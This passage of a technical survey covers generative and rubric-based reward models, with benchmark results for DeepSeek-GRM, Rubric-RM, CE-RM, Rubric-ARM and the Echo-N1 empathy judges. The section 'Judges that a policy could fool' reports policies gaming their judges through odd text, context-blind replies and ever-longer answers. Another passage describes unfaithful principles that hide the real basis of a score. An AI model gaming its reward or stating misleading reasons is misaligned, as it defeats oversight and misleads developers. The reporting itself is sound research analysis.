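The team trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to recognize bad runs. It reads the prompt, the answers and one complete judgment, and estimates the probability that the judgment is correct. Its training data consisted of judgments that the team had labeled correct or incorrect by the same rule as before. Some were unhinted judgments from the first stage, and others came from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so that the data would include the kinds of mistake the meta model had to catch.

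At scoring time it rates all the runs, and only the best-rated ones count toward the sum. If it discards run 2 in the example, A's lead grows from one point to four. If it wrongly discards run 3, B wins 14 to 12. A single mistake like this matters much less with 32 runs.

In the team's experiments with 32 runs, keeping the best 16 gave an average of 72.8%, keeping the best eight gave 72.7%, and keeping only the best one gave 71.5%. Filtering and summing both help, and the exact number of runs kept hardly matters between eight and 16.

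The meta reward model that filters DeepSeek-GRM's judgments is a scalar reward model, so it outputs only a number for each judgment. Someone reviewing a surprising final score can read the principles and reasoning in the discarded judgments, but cannot find out why they were discarded.

### Benchmark results

Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with four other kinds of reward model, which they built on the same base model. Two are scalar models, one that scores each answer by itself and one that reads two answers together. The third follows the Critique-out-Loud method of Ankner and colleagues, which writes a critique and then outputs a number. The fourth is a generative judge that names the better answer without scoring either. They note that this judge went through the same training procedure as DeepSeek-GRM and also writes principles.

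The PPE benchmark has two parts. One contains people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the other contains correct and incorrect answers to questions with checkable solutions. RMB tests how well a reward model judges helpfulness and harmlessness, using pairs of answers and larger sets from which the model has to pick the best. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preference | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
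|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative judge, names the better answer | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Scalar, one answer at a time | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then a number | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Scalar, two answers together | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
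| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs and meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the best average even with one run. Its average is higher than that of the scalar model that reads two answers together only because it leads by 10.8 points on RMB. The scalar model is ahead on the other three scores, by 1.1, 1.1 and 5.0 points. When Liu and colleagues ranked the models on each score and averaged the ranks, the two tied at 2.75.

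The researchers interpret their results as showing that scalar models do well in some areas and badly in others, while DeepSeek-GRM is more even. The table supports this for the scalar models they trained, but other scalar models can do well on RMB. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports a score of 69.3% on the benchmark for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model less than a third the size of DeepSeek-GRM, and 69.0% for one run of DeepSeek-GRM.

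DeepSeek-GRM's clearest weakness is in judging answers that can be checked for correctness. It reached 59.8% on the correctness part of PPE, compared with 66.7% for the scalar model that scores one answer at a time. With 32 runs and the meta model, it reached only 63.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a scalar model may pick up hidden signs of correctness in an answer, whereas a generative model has to find the mistake by reasoning. A principle such as "the calculation should be correct" doesn't help a model that can't do the calculation. They found that reference answers and longer reasoning helped. DeepSeek also recommends checking such answers with a program where possible, and reports weaker results on tasks that depend on outside facts.

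DeepSeek-GRM scored lower than two much larger models with a single run, but higher than both with 32 runs and the meta model. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% on the same four scores, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a scalar model from Nvidia, averaged 70.5%.

#### How much the principles contributed

Removing principle generation lowered DeepSeek-GRM's average for one run by only 2.4 points, from 69.9% to 67.5%, but that was enough to move it from first place in the table to last.

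That comparison is between generated principles and no principles. A version of DeepSeek-GRM trained with a good fixed rubric would have shown whether the benefit comes from tailoring the principles to each prompt or from having any principles at all. The model tends to write nearly fixed principles for simple pairs, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

Training improved the judge far more than filtered principles had in the pilot. Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% on Chat Hard without principles and 68.0% with filtered ones, while *Reason Only When Needed* lists DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 78.3%. But training also improved how the model applies principles, so the gain can't be attributed to better principles alone.

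The evidence that varied principles are why voting helps is weaker. Voting over eight runs raised the full model's score from 69.9%, for its single most probable judgment, to 70.6%. The version without principles rose from 67.5% to 68.0%. If voting helped mainly because each run used new principles, the difference between these gains of 0.7 and 0.5 points should be larger.

The paper also measures the gain over a single randomly sampled judgment, which averages 67.9% accuracy. Eight runs add 2.7 points to that figure, and 32 runs add 3.1. Part of this gain only makes up for sampling at random, since a random judgment is on average two points less accurate than the most probable one. Compared with the most probable judgment, 32 runs add 1.1 points, and the meta model adds another 1.8.

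#### More runs or a larger model

The team used RewardBench to test the claim in the paper's title, that extra computation at scoring time can replace a larger model. They put larger DeepSeek models, with up to 671 billion parameters, through the first stage of training. Summing the scores from 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched the largest model's performance. With the meta model, eight runs were enough to beat the largest model.

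This result is useful for anyone whose hardware can't fit a 671-billion-parameter model, but it's less clear that the smaller model saves computation. The largest model is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each word it writes, while the smaller one uses all of them in every run. The smaller model had also gone through reinforcement learning.

The team tested DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, on a sample of 300 RewardBench items. It did worse than their 236-billion-parameter reward model, so longer reasoning did not replace training on judgments.

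### Cost and limits

DeepSeek trained the model in about 35 hours on 128 A100 graphics processors. The total, roughly 4,500 processor-hours, is modest for a company that trains large language models.

Scoring takes the larger share of the computation. After reinforcement learning, the average judgment was between 218 and 376 tokens (words or parts of words) long, depending on the kind of prompt. At that length, 32 runs produce roughly 7,000 to 12,000 tokens for one set of answers, and the meta model then has to read them all. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative models are less efficient than scalar ones, which hinders their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They add that the runs can be done in parallel, so with enough hardware eight shouldn't take much longer than one. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation.

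The paper's final version, from September 2025, also calls the risk of unfaithful principles "non-negligible". A principle is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what determined the score. If the model cites a principle about asking before advising but gave the listening reply an 8 because of its short sentences, the policy will learn to write short sentences, and a developer who reads the principle won't notice.

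DeepSeek released both sizes of the reward model and lists reinforcement learning, language model evaluation and data collection as suitable uses. For production, it instead recommends DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model, because V3 is larger and has more recent training data. It advises against using the reward model for final medical or legal decisions without human review.

### Later comparisons and uses

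In April 2026, *Reason Only When Needed* reported a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model that scored 74.3% on RMB. That is more than five points above a single run of DeepSeek-GRM-27B and four points above its best result with voting.

Scores for the same model vary between papers. Liu and colleagues report 82.9% on RewardBench for the 16-billion-parameter version, while *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports 76.8%. Differences in prompts or sampling could explain some of the gap. The gap of six points is more than twice the gain that the 27-billion-parameter model got from writing principles, so a lead of one or two points between reward models from different papers means little.

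The results may also depend on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that scalar models did better than generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved only marginally up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. DeepSeek-GRM and the scalar model it was compared with nearly tied at 27 billion, which fits that pattern, and a comparison at a larger size might favor generated principles more.

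Other teams have reused parts of the method. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of combining several judgments to a reward model for personal taste. The model infers an individual user's preferences and writes a scoring rubric to match. At test time, it combines several of these scoring schemes and also draws on the preferences of similar users, which improves results by about 3%. PereGRM, a reward model for empathy, borrows DeepSeek's two-stage training. DeepSeek's own later model reports describe generative reward models that use a rubric for each prompt.

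## Mid-2025 to early 2026: models trained to write rubrics

With Self-Principled Critique Tuning, DeepSeek trained one model to write criteria and apply them in the same passage, and rewarded it only for the verdict. From mid-2025, several teams separated the two tasks, which let them write a rubric once and reuse it, check it before use, or train the model that wrote it. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that research has partly shifted from judging answers to building, filtering and maintaining rubrics.

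### Rubrics written once, before training

The simplest version uses general-purpose language models to write the rubrics instead of a trained generator. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated a rubric for each training prompt this way, then used the stored rubrics throughout a GRPO run.

The team at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. Each model received the question and a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's advice. Its instructions were to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check one at a time, and to label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

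One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction works out to 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric lists the formula and the dose of about 150 as essential, and the calculation steps, the patient's data and the reason for a partial correction as important. It also includes one optional criterion and one pitfall about the risks of overcorrection.

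Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning such a rubric into a reward. In one, called explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and a program divides the weighted sum of the marks by the total weight.

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, with credit for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose an answer gets the formula, the steps and the patient's data right, but tells the doctor to give all 780 milliequivalents, a dose five times too high. It could still score (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.45.

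In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. It can treat the dangerous dose as decisive, but nobody can check how it weighed the criteria.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Implicit aggregation worked best overall. Compared with the same judge scoring answers without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, where physicians' rubrics grade clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is useful because that test scores answers only on correctness, not on whether they meet a rubric.

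A fixed rubric of four general criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, but those also contained facts from the reference answers, so this comparison doesn't show how much tailoring alone helped. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, the team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
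|---|---|
| Judge's score, without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

A rubric generated from the prompt alone helped the judge about as much as a reference answer did. Rubrics generated with reference answers did about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

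Differences of about a point mean little here, because rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers led to a score of 35.9% in this test and 37.2% in another on the same benchmark. In the second test, removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls made no difference, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The range of criteria may therefore matter more than their weights.

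The team also compared rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the best policy, which scored 34.2%, but rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than those from the 32-billion-parameter version (31.9% versus 31.1%). General ability seems to predict only roughly how well a model writes rubrics, which is one reason to train a model for the task.

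### A rubric inside the reasoning

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which appeared two months before *Rubrics as Rewards*, describes a pairwise reward model trained to write its rubric as part of its reasoning. The model reads the prompt and both answers, then classifies the task. For a chat task, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the answers. For a mathematics or coding task, it solves the problem and checks the answers against its solution. The team first trained the model to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models, then used GRPO with the same right-or-wrong reward as DeepSeek. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model tested, which has 70 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues later measured only 59.3% for this version on the correctness part of PPE, no better than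 DeepSeek's reward model, although solving the problem first should help where DeepSeek's model was weak.

### Rubrics that explain a known preference

Training a separate rubric generator requires examples of good rubrics, and hiring experts to write thousands of them is too expensive. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produced examples from existing preference pairs. A language model read a prompt, both answers and the preference label, then wrote criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one.

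The criteria are either hard rules, which are requirements stated in the prompt, such as a word limit, or principles, which are general qualities, such as sound reasoning. The failed-exam message states no requirements, so its criteria would all be principles. If the listening reply were preferred, one principle might be "finds out what the user wants before advising".

To filter the rubrics, the team gave the same language model each rubric and the two answers, without the label, and had it choose the better answer. They kept the rubric only if the choice matched the label. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write the surviving rubrics and another to judge answers with them. They call the pair Rubric-RM.

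As with DeepSeek's filtered principles, a rubric that leads to the right verdict on one pair may still describe poorly what people value. For example, "Uses no exclamation marks" would also pick out the listening reply. Training on many rubrics may remove some criteria based on accidental differences, because a generator that reads only the prompt can't predict which of these differences will separate the answers.

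The paper is inconsistent about whether the generator reads only the prompt. Its training formula gives the generator only the prompt, but its formula for scoring new answers also gives it both answers, which would let the criteria depend on them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-RM on ten sets of answer pairs, several of which check whether an answer follows instructions. It averaged 68.5%, compared with 61.7% for the better of two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% when it wrote a rubric and then judged with it, without further training. Taking a majority vote over five judgments raised Rubric-RM's average to 71.2%.

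One test prompt called for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM listed the length limit as a hard rule and rejected an answer that broke it. Two other reward models chose that answer because they rated it more vivid.

The team also used Rubric-RM to label answer pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without scoring each answer. The resulting policy scored 79.9% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. Before DPO, the policy scored 77.3%, and a policy trained on labels from Skywork, a scalar model, scored 76.0%. On HealthBench the gain was smaller, from 21.6% to 23.8%.

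### Separate rewards for criteria and evaluations

Rubric-RM's generator learns by imitation, so its training gives it no feedback on which of its own rubrics work. Hu and colleagues addressed this with CE-RM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reward model that writes criteria from the prompt alone and then scores each answer separately. Its reinforcement learning uses one reward for the criteria and another for the evaluations.

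The data came from a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The team kept about 29,000 that an untrained Qwen3-4B judged correctly no more than 60% of the time, then selected 12,000 with a balanced mix of tasks. For each pair, the larger Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of criteria and evaluated both answers three times under each set. In about 5,700 pairs, the preferred answer's lowest score was higher than the other answer's highest score under at least one set of criteria. CE-RM first learned to imitate about 2,200 of Qwen3-Max's criteria and evaluations, selected by a stricter version of the same check, and then trained on the 5,700 pairs with reinforcement learning.

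In reinforcement learning, CE-RM writes four sets of criteria for each prompt. Under each set, it evaluates both answers n times, with n = 2. A set of criteria c earns

reward(c) = (number of score pairs in which the preferred answer is higher) / n²

Suppose that under one set of criteria, the listening reply, which is the preferred answer, scores 8 and 6 in two evaluations, and the study plan scores 7 and 5. The preferred answer scores higher in every possible pair except 6 against 7, so the criteria earn 0.75. Each evaluation's reward is the share of its comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher. The 8 earns 1.0 because it is above both of the study plan's scores, and the 6 earns 0.5 because it is above only one. For the study plan, the 5 earns 1.0 and the 7 earns 0.5. An evaluation in the wrong format earns nothing.

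GRPO then makes comparisons within three separate groups: sets of criteria, evaluations of the preferred answer, and evaluations of the worse answer. In DeepSeek's training, one careless critique could penalize good principles. CE-RM reduces this risk by using an average as the reward for each set of criteria.

CE-RM averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks, or 80.2% when the team averaged the scores from four runs. On the correctness part of PPE it scored 69.7%, ten points above DeepSeek's model, which has nearly seven times as many parameters but an older base model. Training with CE-RM also produced a better policy than training with CompassJudger1-32B, a pointwise judge eight times as large. With GRPO groups of eight, CE-RM's policy led by almost ten points on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

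### Training the generator and the judge in turns

Much of the *OpenRubrics* team went on to use reinforcement learning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which again uses two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy, the generator, writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The other, the judge, reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, and chooses the better answer. Both copies first imitate examples and then learn from preference pairs in the OpenRubrics data.

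Training both copies at once is difficult because each one's reward depends on the other's current behavior, so the training target keeps changing (researchers call it non-stationary). Suppose the generator writes "finds out what the user wants before advising", but the judge still applies criteria poorly and wrongly marks the study plan as meeting it. The generator then learns to avoid a good criterion, though the judge might have applied it correctly a few updates later. Meanwhile, the judge has been training on rubrics that the generator no longer writes.

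Rubric-ARM alternates between training a rubric generator and a judge, freezing one while the other learns. First, the generator writes one rubric for each training item, and the judge trains on these stored rubrics, with one reward for reaching the right verdict and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. Then the generator trains with the judge frozen. It writes several rubrics for each prompt, and each rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict with it and 0 if not. The cycle runs three times, each time on a new part of the data.

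Xu and colleagues analyze the noise in these updates. Each update follows a gradient, a direction for changing the model's parameters that comes from a few sampled outputs and so varies by chance. Let p(r) be the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict with rubric r. Let uⱼ and uᵣ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct verdict and of the rubric. Then

variance for the judge, with r fixed = p(r)(1 − p(r)) · ‖uⱼ‖²

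variance for the generator = average over r of p(r)(1 − p(r)) · ‖uᵣ‖² + variance over r of p(r)·uᵣ

The judge's updates vary only because its verdict is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The generator's updates have that noise too, plus noise from differences in success rate between rubrics. A better judge reduces the first kind of noise, which is a reason to train the judge first. When the success rate with rubric r, p(r), rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor p(r)(1 − p(r)) falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Under an assumption about the relative sizes of the two gradients, the paper proves that the generator's updates are noisier overall.

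The proof supports the order of training more directly than it supports alternation, because both formulas already hold the other model fixed. The team's experiment also tested the order, and training the generator first lowered average accuracy on the ten test sets from 74.8% to 72.4%. Most of the drop came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. The average loss on the other nine was 0.8 points.

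CE-RM updates criteria and evaluations together, and Hu and colleagues report that its scores became steadier as training went on. CE-RM may avoid the instability because it scores each set of criteria by an average over several evaluations, whereas Rubric-ARM's generator learns from one verdict per rubric. Alternation is a reasonable remedy, but probably not the only one.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM in the same paper and 74.0% for the best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team included for reference, reached 78.5%. On a benchmark of writing preferences from outside its training data, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and Rubric-RM 60.3%. Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds to judge 100 prompts, compared with 105 seconds for Rubric-RM, which tends to write longer rubrics.

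Xu and colleagues compared each sampled answer in a GRPO group only with the policy's most probable answer, to avoid comparing every pair. Each comparison used the same rubric and was run twice, with the two answers shown in both orders. A sampled answer receives a reward of 1 if it wins both times and 0.5 if it wins once. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained this way averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction following and general chat, up from 46.8 before training. The same model trained with RM-R1 as the reward model averaged 52.3.

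### How much the criteria contribute

These systems learn both to write criteria and to apply them, and most of the headline comparisons measure the combined effect. Rubric-RM scores 9.6 points higher than untrained Qwen3-8B, but with both a new generator and a new judge. Rubric-ARM scores 4.7 points higher than Rubric-RM, again with both components changed. Pairing Rubric-ARM's generator with Rubric-RM's judge would help separate the effects.

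Three other comparisons isolate the criteria better. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1: reinforcement learning without and with the rubric instructions | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| OpenRubrics: an untrained judge without and with a generated rubric | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| CE-RM: criteria from the imitation stage and from the fully trained model | 80.0 | 81.1 |

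In RM-R1, training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 85.8% to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning without rubrics accounted for 3.7 points of the gain. Asking the model to write a rubric (or, for reasoning tasks, a solution) added only 0.6 points.

The OpenRubrics comparison shows a larger effect, though about 70% of the gain came from two of the ten test sets. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on precise instruction following but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench. A rubric seems most useful when the prompt contains requirements that a judge might overlook, and it can lower accuracy when the better answer is already easy to recognize.

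The CE-RM comparison comes closest to measuring how much reinforcement learning improves the criteria. The fully trained model evaluated the answers in both cases, so only the source of the criteria differed. Better criteria added 1.1 points, out of a total improvement of 8.3 over the untrained model. This figure may be slightly too high, because the model had practiced evaluating with its own criteria. The trained model's criteria also made scores more consistent. Across four samples of new criteria, the variance of an answer's score was 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the earlier criteria.

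Hu and colleagues argue that optimizing the criteria matters more than optimizing the evaluations, and cite a test of how many of each to sample in training. Four sets of criteria with two evaluations per answer gave 77.4%, while three sets with three evaluations gave 75.3% with about the same compute. But four sets with one evaluation gave 73.6%, slightly less than the 74.1% from two sets with two. These results support sampling several of both, and the 1.1-point gain suggests that most of the improvement in accuracy came from learning to evaluate.

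### Better rubrics without training

If training a model to write criteria adds only a little accuracy, a model without that training might do as well with a better procedure. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a procedure, recursive rubric decomposition, which does not change the parameters of the generator or the judge.

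A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. The judge later scores different answers, so one rubric can serve a whole GRPO group. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it counts as too broad and the model has to split it. For the failed-exam message, six of the eight samples might meet "shows empathy". The model could split it into "responds to the fact that the user has failed before" and "finds out what the user wants before advising".

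New criteria must pass two filters. The first removes any criterion that favors answers from Llama-3-8B over those from the stronger GPT-4o, on the assumption that such a criterion rewards worse answers. The second removes criteria that overlap with existing ones. The cycle stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs, rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

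The first filter fails if people prefer something that the weaker model happens to do, such as keeping an answer short. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend switching the filter off or adjusting it for questions where values matter, such as how cautious an answer should be. Too much splitting can also produce criteria that describe quirks of the eight samples.

The last step sets the weights. Let w be the list of weights, μ the strength of each criterion's link to the true preference, and Σ the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, which records how far they go wrong together. Under the paper's assumptions,

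probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp( −(wᵀμ)² / (2·wᵀΣw) )

The bound falls when criteria track the preference well and rises when they make the same mistakes. If m criteria are equally good and every pair has a correlation of ρ, they are worth m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.5, going from seven criteria to 20 raises that number only from 1.75 to 1.9.

Finding the best weights would require μ, and so would require preference labels. Shen and colleagues instead estimate Σ from unlabeled scores and set

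w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1

where 1 is a list of ones. This lowers the weights of criteria that tend to agree. Suppose "warm" and "kind" have a correlation of 0.8, "accurate" is unrelated to either, and all three vary equally. Their weights become 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 instead of a third each. The two near-synonyms still hold 60% of the weight, so the formula reduces double counting without eliminating it.

The paper reports that the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 73.3%. The table shows how much each step contributed and includes results on human preferences from PPE. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged the answers throughout.

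| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE, preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Decomposed and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Decomposed and filtered, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Decomposed and filtered, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

On JudgeBench, 11.2 of the 17.7 points came from reading sample answers, before any decomposition. Half of those samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, the full method reached only 62.3%. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so Gemini's samples may have supplied correct solutions that GPT-4o turned into criteria. The test set has only 350 pairs, so the 0.9-point difference between the last two rows amounts to three pairs.

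The evidence for decomposition is better on PPE, which has about 10,200 pairs. Rubrics written from sample answers did worse there than no rubric. Decomposing and filtering those rubrics raised their score by 6.5 points, and the correlation-aware weights added another 2.5.

The poor results for rubrics written from the prompt alone seem to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that such criteria slightly improved Qwen3-Max's judgments. The difference may come from how the judges use the criteria. Hu and colleagues' judge gives an overall score and can adjust it for qualities the criteria miss, whereas Shen and colleagues add up yes-or-no verdicts, so two answers that meet the same broad criteria tie. These ties could help explain why accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

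A trained generator writes a rubric in one pass, while decomposition needs eight sample answers and repeated calls to a large model for every prompt. Developers can write the rubrics before training the policy, as Gunjal and colleagues did, so the computation needed to write them doesn't grow with the number of answers the policy samples.

Shen and colleagues used the method to train two policies on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Rewards rose by up to 160% during training, versus 10–20% for earlier rubric methods, but these percentages aren't comparable because each method measured reward with its own rubrics. The differences were smaller on BiGGen Bench, an outside benchmark of general abilities. Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 79.2% after training with ordinary rubrics written from sample answers, and 82.8% after training with decomposed rubrics. For Llama-3.1-8B,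 the scores were 67.0%, 66.9% and 71.1%.

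## November 2025 to June 2026: generated criteria and empathy scores

A rubric generator that reads only the prompt can identify stated requirements, such as a word limit. Emotional support is harder because people often don't say what kind they want. From November 2025, several teams built reward models that work out what suits a particular user or conversation before scoring a reply. PERM, an empathy reward model from the same period, kept its criteria fixed and relied on combining the scores differently.

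### Why empathy strains a fixed rubric

In the failed-exam example, the listening reply names the user's feeling and asks whether they want to talk. An expressive user may welcome that, while a reserved user who mentioned the exam only in passing may find it too familiar. Under a fixed criterion such as "warm", the reply scores the same for both users. A broader criterion such as "suits this user" applies to both, but the judge has to infer what suits the user and may do so differently from one reply to the next.

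In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to AI companions. They argue that asking users about their preferences doesn't solve the problem, because people often don't know what they will need. Someone may say they like enthusiastic replies, then want calm, practical advice during a stressful week. When human annotators rate a reply to somebody else, their ratings also tend to drift toward what they would have liked themselves.

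### Echo-N1: inferring the user from the conversation

Echo-N1 is a companion model that NatureSelect built on Qwen3-32B. Its empathy judge reads the conversation so far, infers a profile of the user, and decides whether a reply's approach fits that profile. The judge follows a short set of general principles for inferring and using the profile. The profile serves the same purpose as a prompt-specific rubric, although the judge writes it as reasoning rather than as a list of weighted criteria.

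The judge doesn't give the policy's reply a score on an absolute scale. It compares the reply with a reference reply to the same message:

empathy reward = 1 if P(policy's reply is ideal) > P(reference reply is ideal), otherwise 0

Both probabilities depend on the user's last message and the earlier conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference replies, and the team chose ones that Gemini had graded 3 out of 5, so the policy has to beat a mediocre reply to earn the reward. The team also dropped prompts where the policy already consistently beat the reference, since the policy would learn little from them under GRPO.

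A second judge estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the reply:

human-likeness reward = 1 if P(human) > P(machine), otherwise 0

total reward = empathy reward + human-likeness reward

A reply can therefore score 0, 1 or 2. The training prompts also included casual chat. The team had no reference replies for these prompts and used only the human-likeness reward.

#### Training the empathy judge

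The team began with conversations that human annotators had produced. For each one, Gemini described the user, listed likely preferences and sensitivities, and wrote guidelines for a good reply. It then wrote five replies graded from 1 to 5. The annotator who produced the conversation checked this work, which made it less likely that outsiders' tastes would shape the results. Gemini then revised the weaker replies until it had a best version, and the team paired that version with the lower-graded replies. The team left replies graded 4 or 5 unrevised because Gemini's revisions often made them worse.

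The judge learned from these preference pairs by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward in the second stage was

judge's reward = quality of the reasoning × correctness of the verdict

where the first factor runs from 0 to 1 and the second is 0 or 1. The first factor depends partly on how many of the key reasoning steps the judge covers. A correct verdict with a reasoning score of 0.6 earns 0.6, and a wrong verdict earns nothing however good the reasoning looks. DeepSeek's rule, in contrast, gives full reward to any correct verdict. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reasoning factor, the judge's reward quickly reached its ceiling while its accuracy on held-out examples fell. That supports the concern, raised by Lai and colleagues' results, that rewarding verdicts alone lets a model get by on unsound reasons.

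#### Judges that a policy could fool

The team first tried a prompted general-purpose language model as the human-likeness judge. The reward kept rising during training, but the policy produced strange text that the judge classified as human writing. The team collected these outputs into a set of adversarial replies and tested several judges on them. The figures are their accuracies in percent.

| Human-likeness judge | Ordinary test set | Adversarial replies |
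|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Trained judge, sees only the reply | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Trained judge, also sees the conversation | 89.5 | 31.3 |

Random guessing would get half of either set right. The prompted models scored low on the adversarial replies partly because the team chose replies that had already fooled a prompted judge. Their scores on the ordinary test set are better evidence that they couldn't do the task.

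The more accurate of the two trained judges made the worse reward model. The judge that sees only the reply scores far higher in the table, but when Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring what the user had said. They used the other judge instead, although it missed more than two-thirds of the adversarial replies. That judge's training data included conversations in which the team had replaced a user message with one from a different dialogue, so it had learned to check whether a reply makes sense in its context.

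The empathy judges show a similar pattern. The team tested them on preference pairs from the same annotators as the training data, and on pairs with replies by Kimi-K2, another language model. The generative judges had to pick the preferred reply in both orders, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time.

| Empathy judge | Same annotators | Replies by Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B, a scalar model trained on the same pairs | 98.0 | 78.3 |
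| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 77.7 | 56.6 |
| Trained judge, 8 billion parameters | 83.2 | 53.5 |
| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters | 93.3 | 69.0 |

The scalar model beat the team's 32-billion-parameter judge on both sets, but it failed in policy training within the first few thousand samples, as the policy learned to write longer and longer replies until they reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training pairs tended to be longer, and the scalar model had apparently learned to reward length. With the generative judge, reward rose steadily and the replies did not grow out of control.

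Written reasoning doesn't explain all of that difference. Comparing the policy's reply with a reference delayed the scalar model's collapse from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000, and replacing its continuous score with a yes-or-no reward also delayed it. The generative judge had both protections. It also ran alongside the human-likeness judge, which may have discouraged long-winded replies.

Gemini scored 92% when judging replies by Kimi-K2, compared with 69% for the trained judge. But it needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, which the team had designed with psychologists, and it did far worse with a shorter version. The team decided against using Gemini for training because thousands of such calls would have been slow and expensive.

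#### What the policy gained

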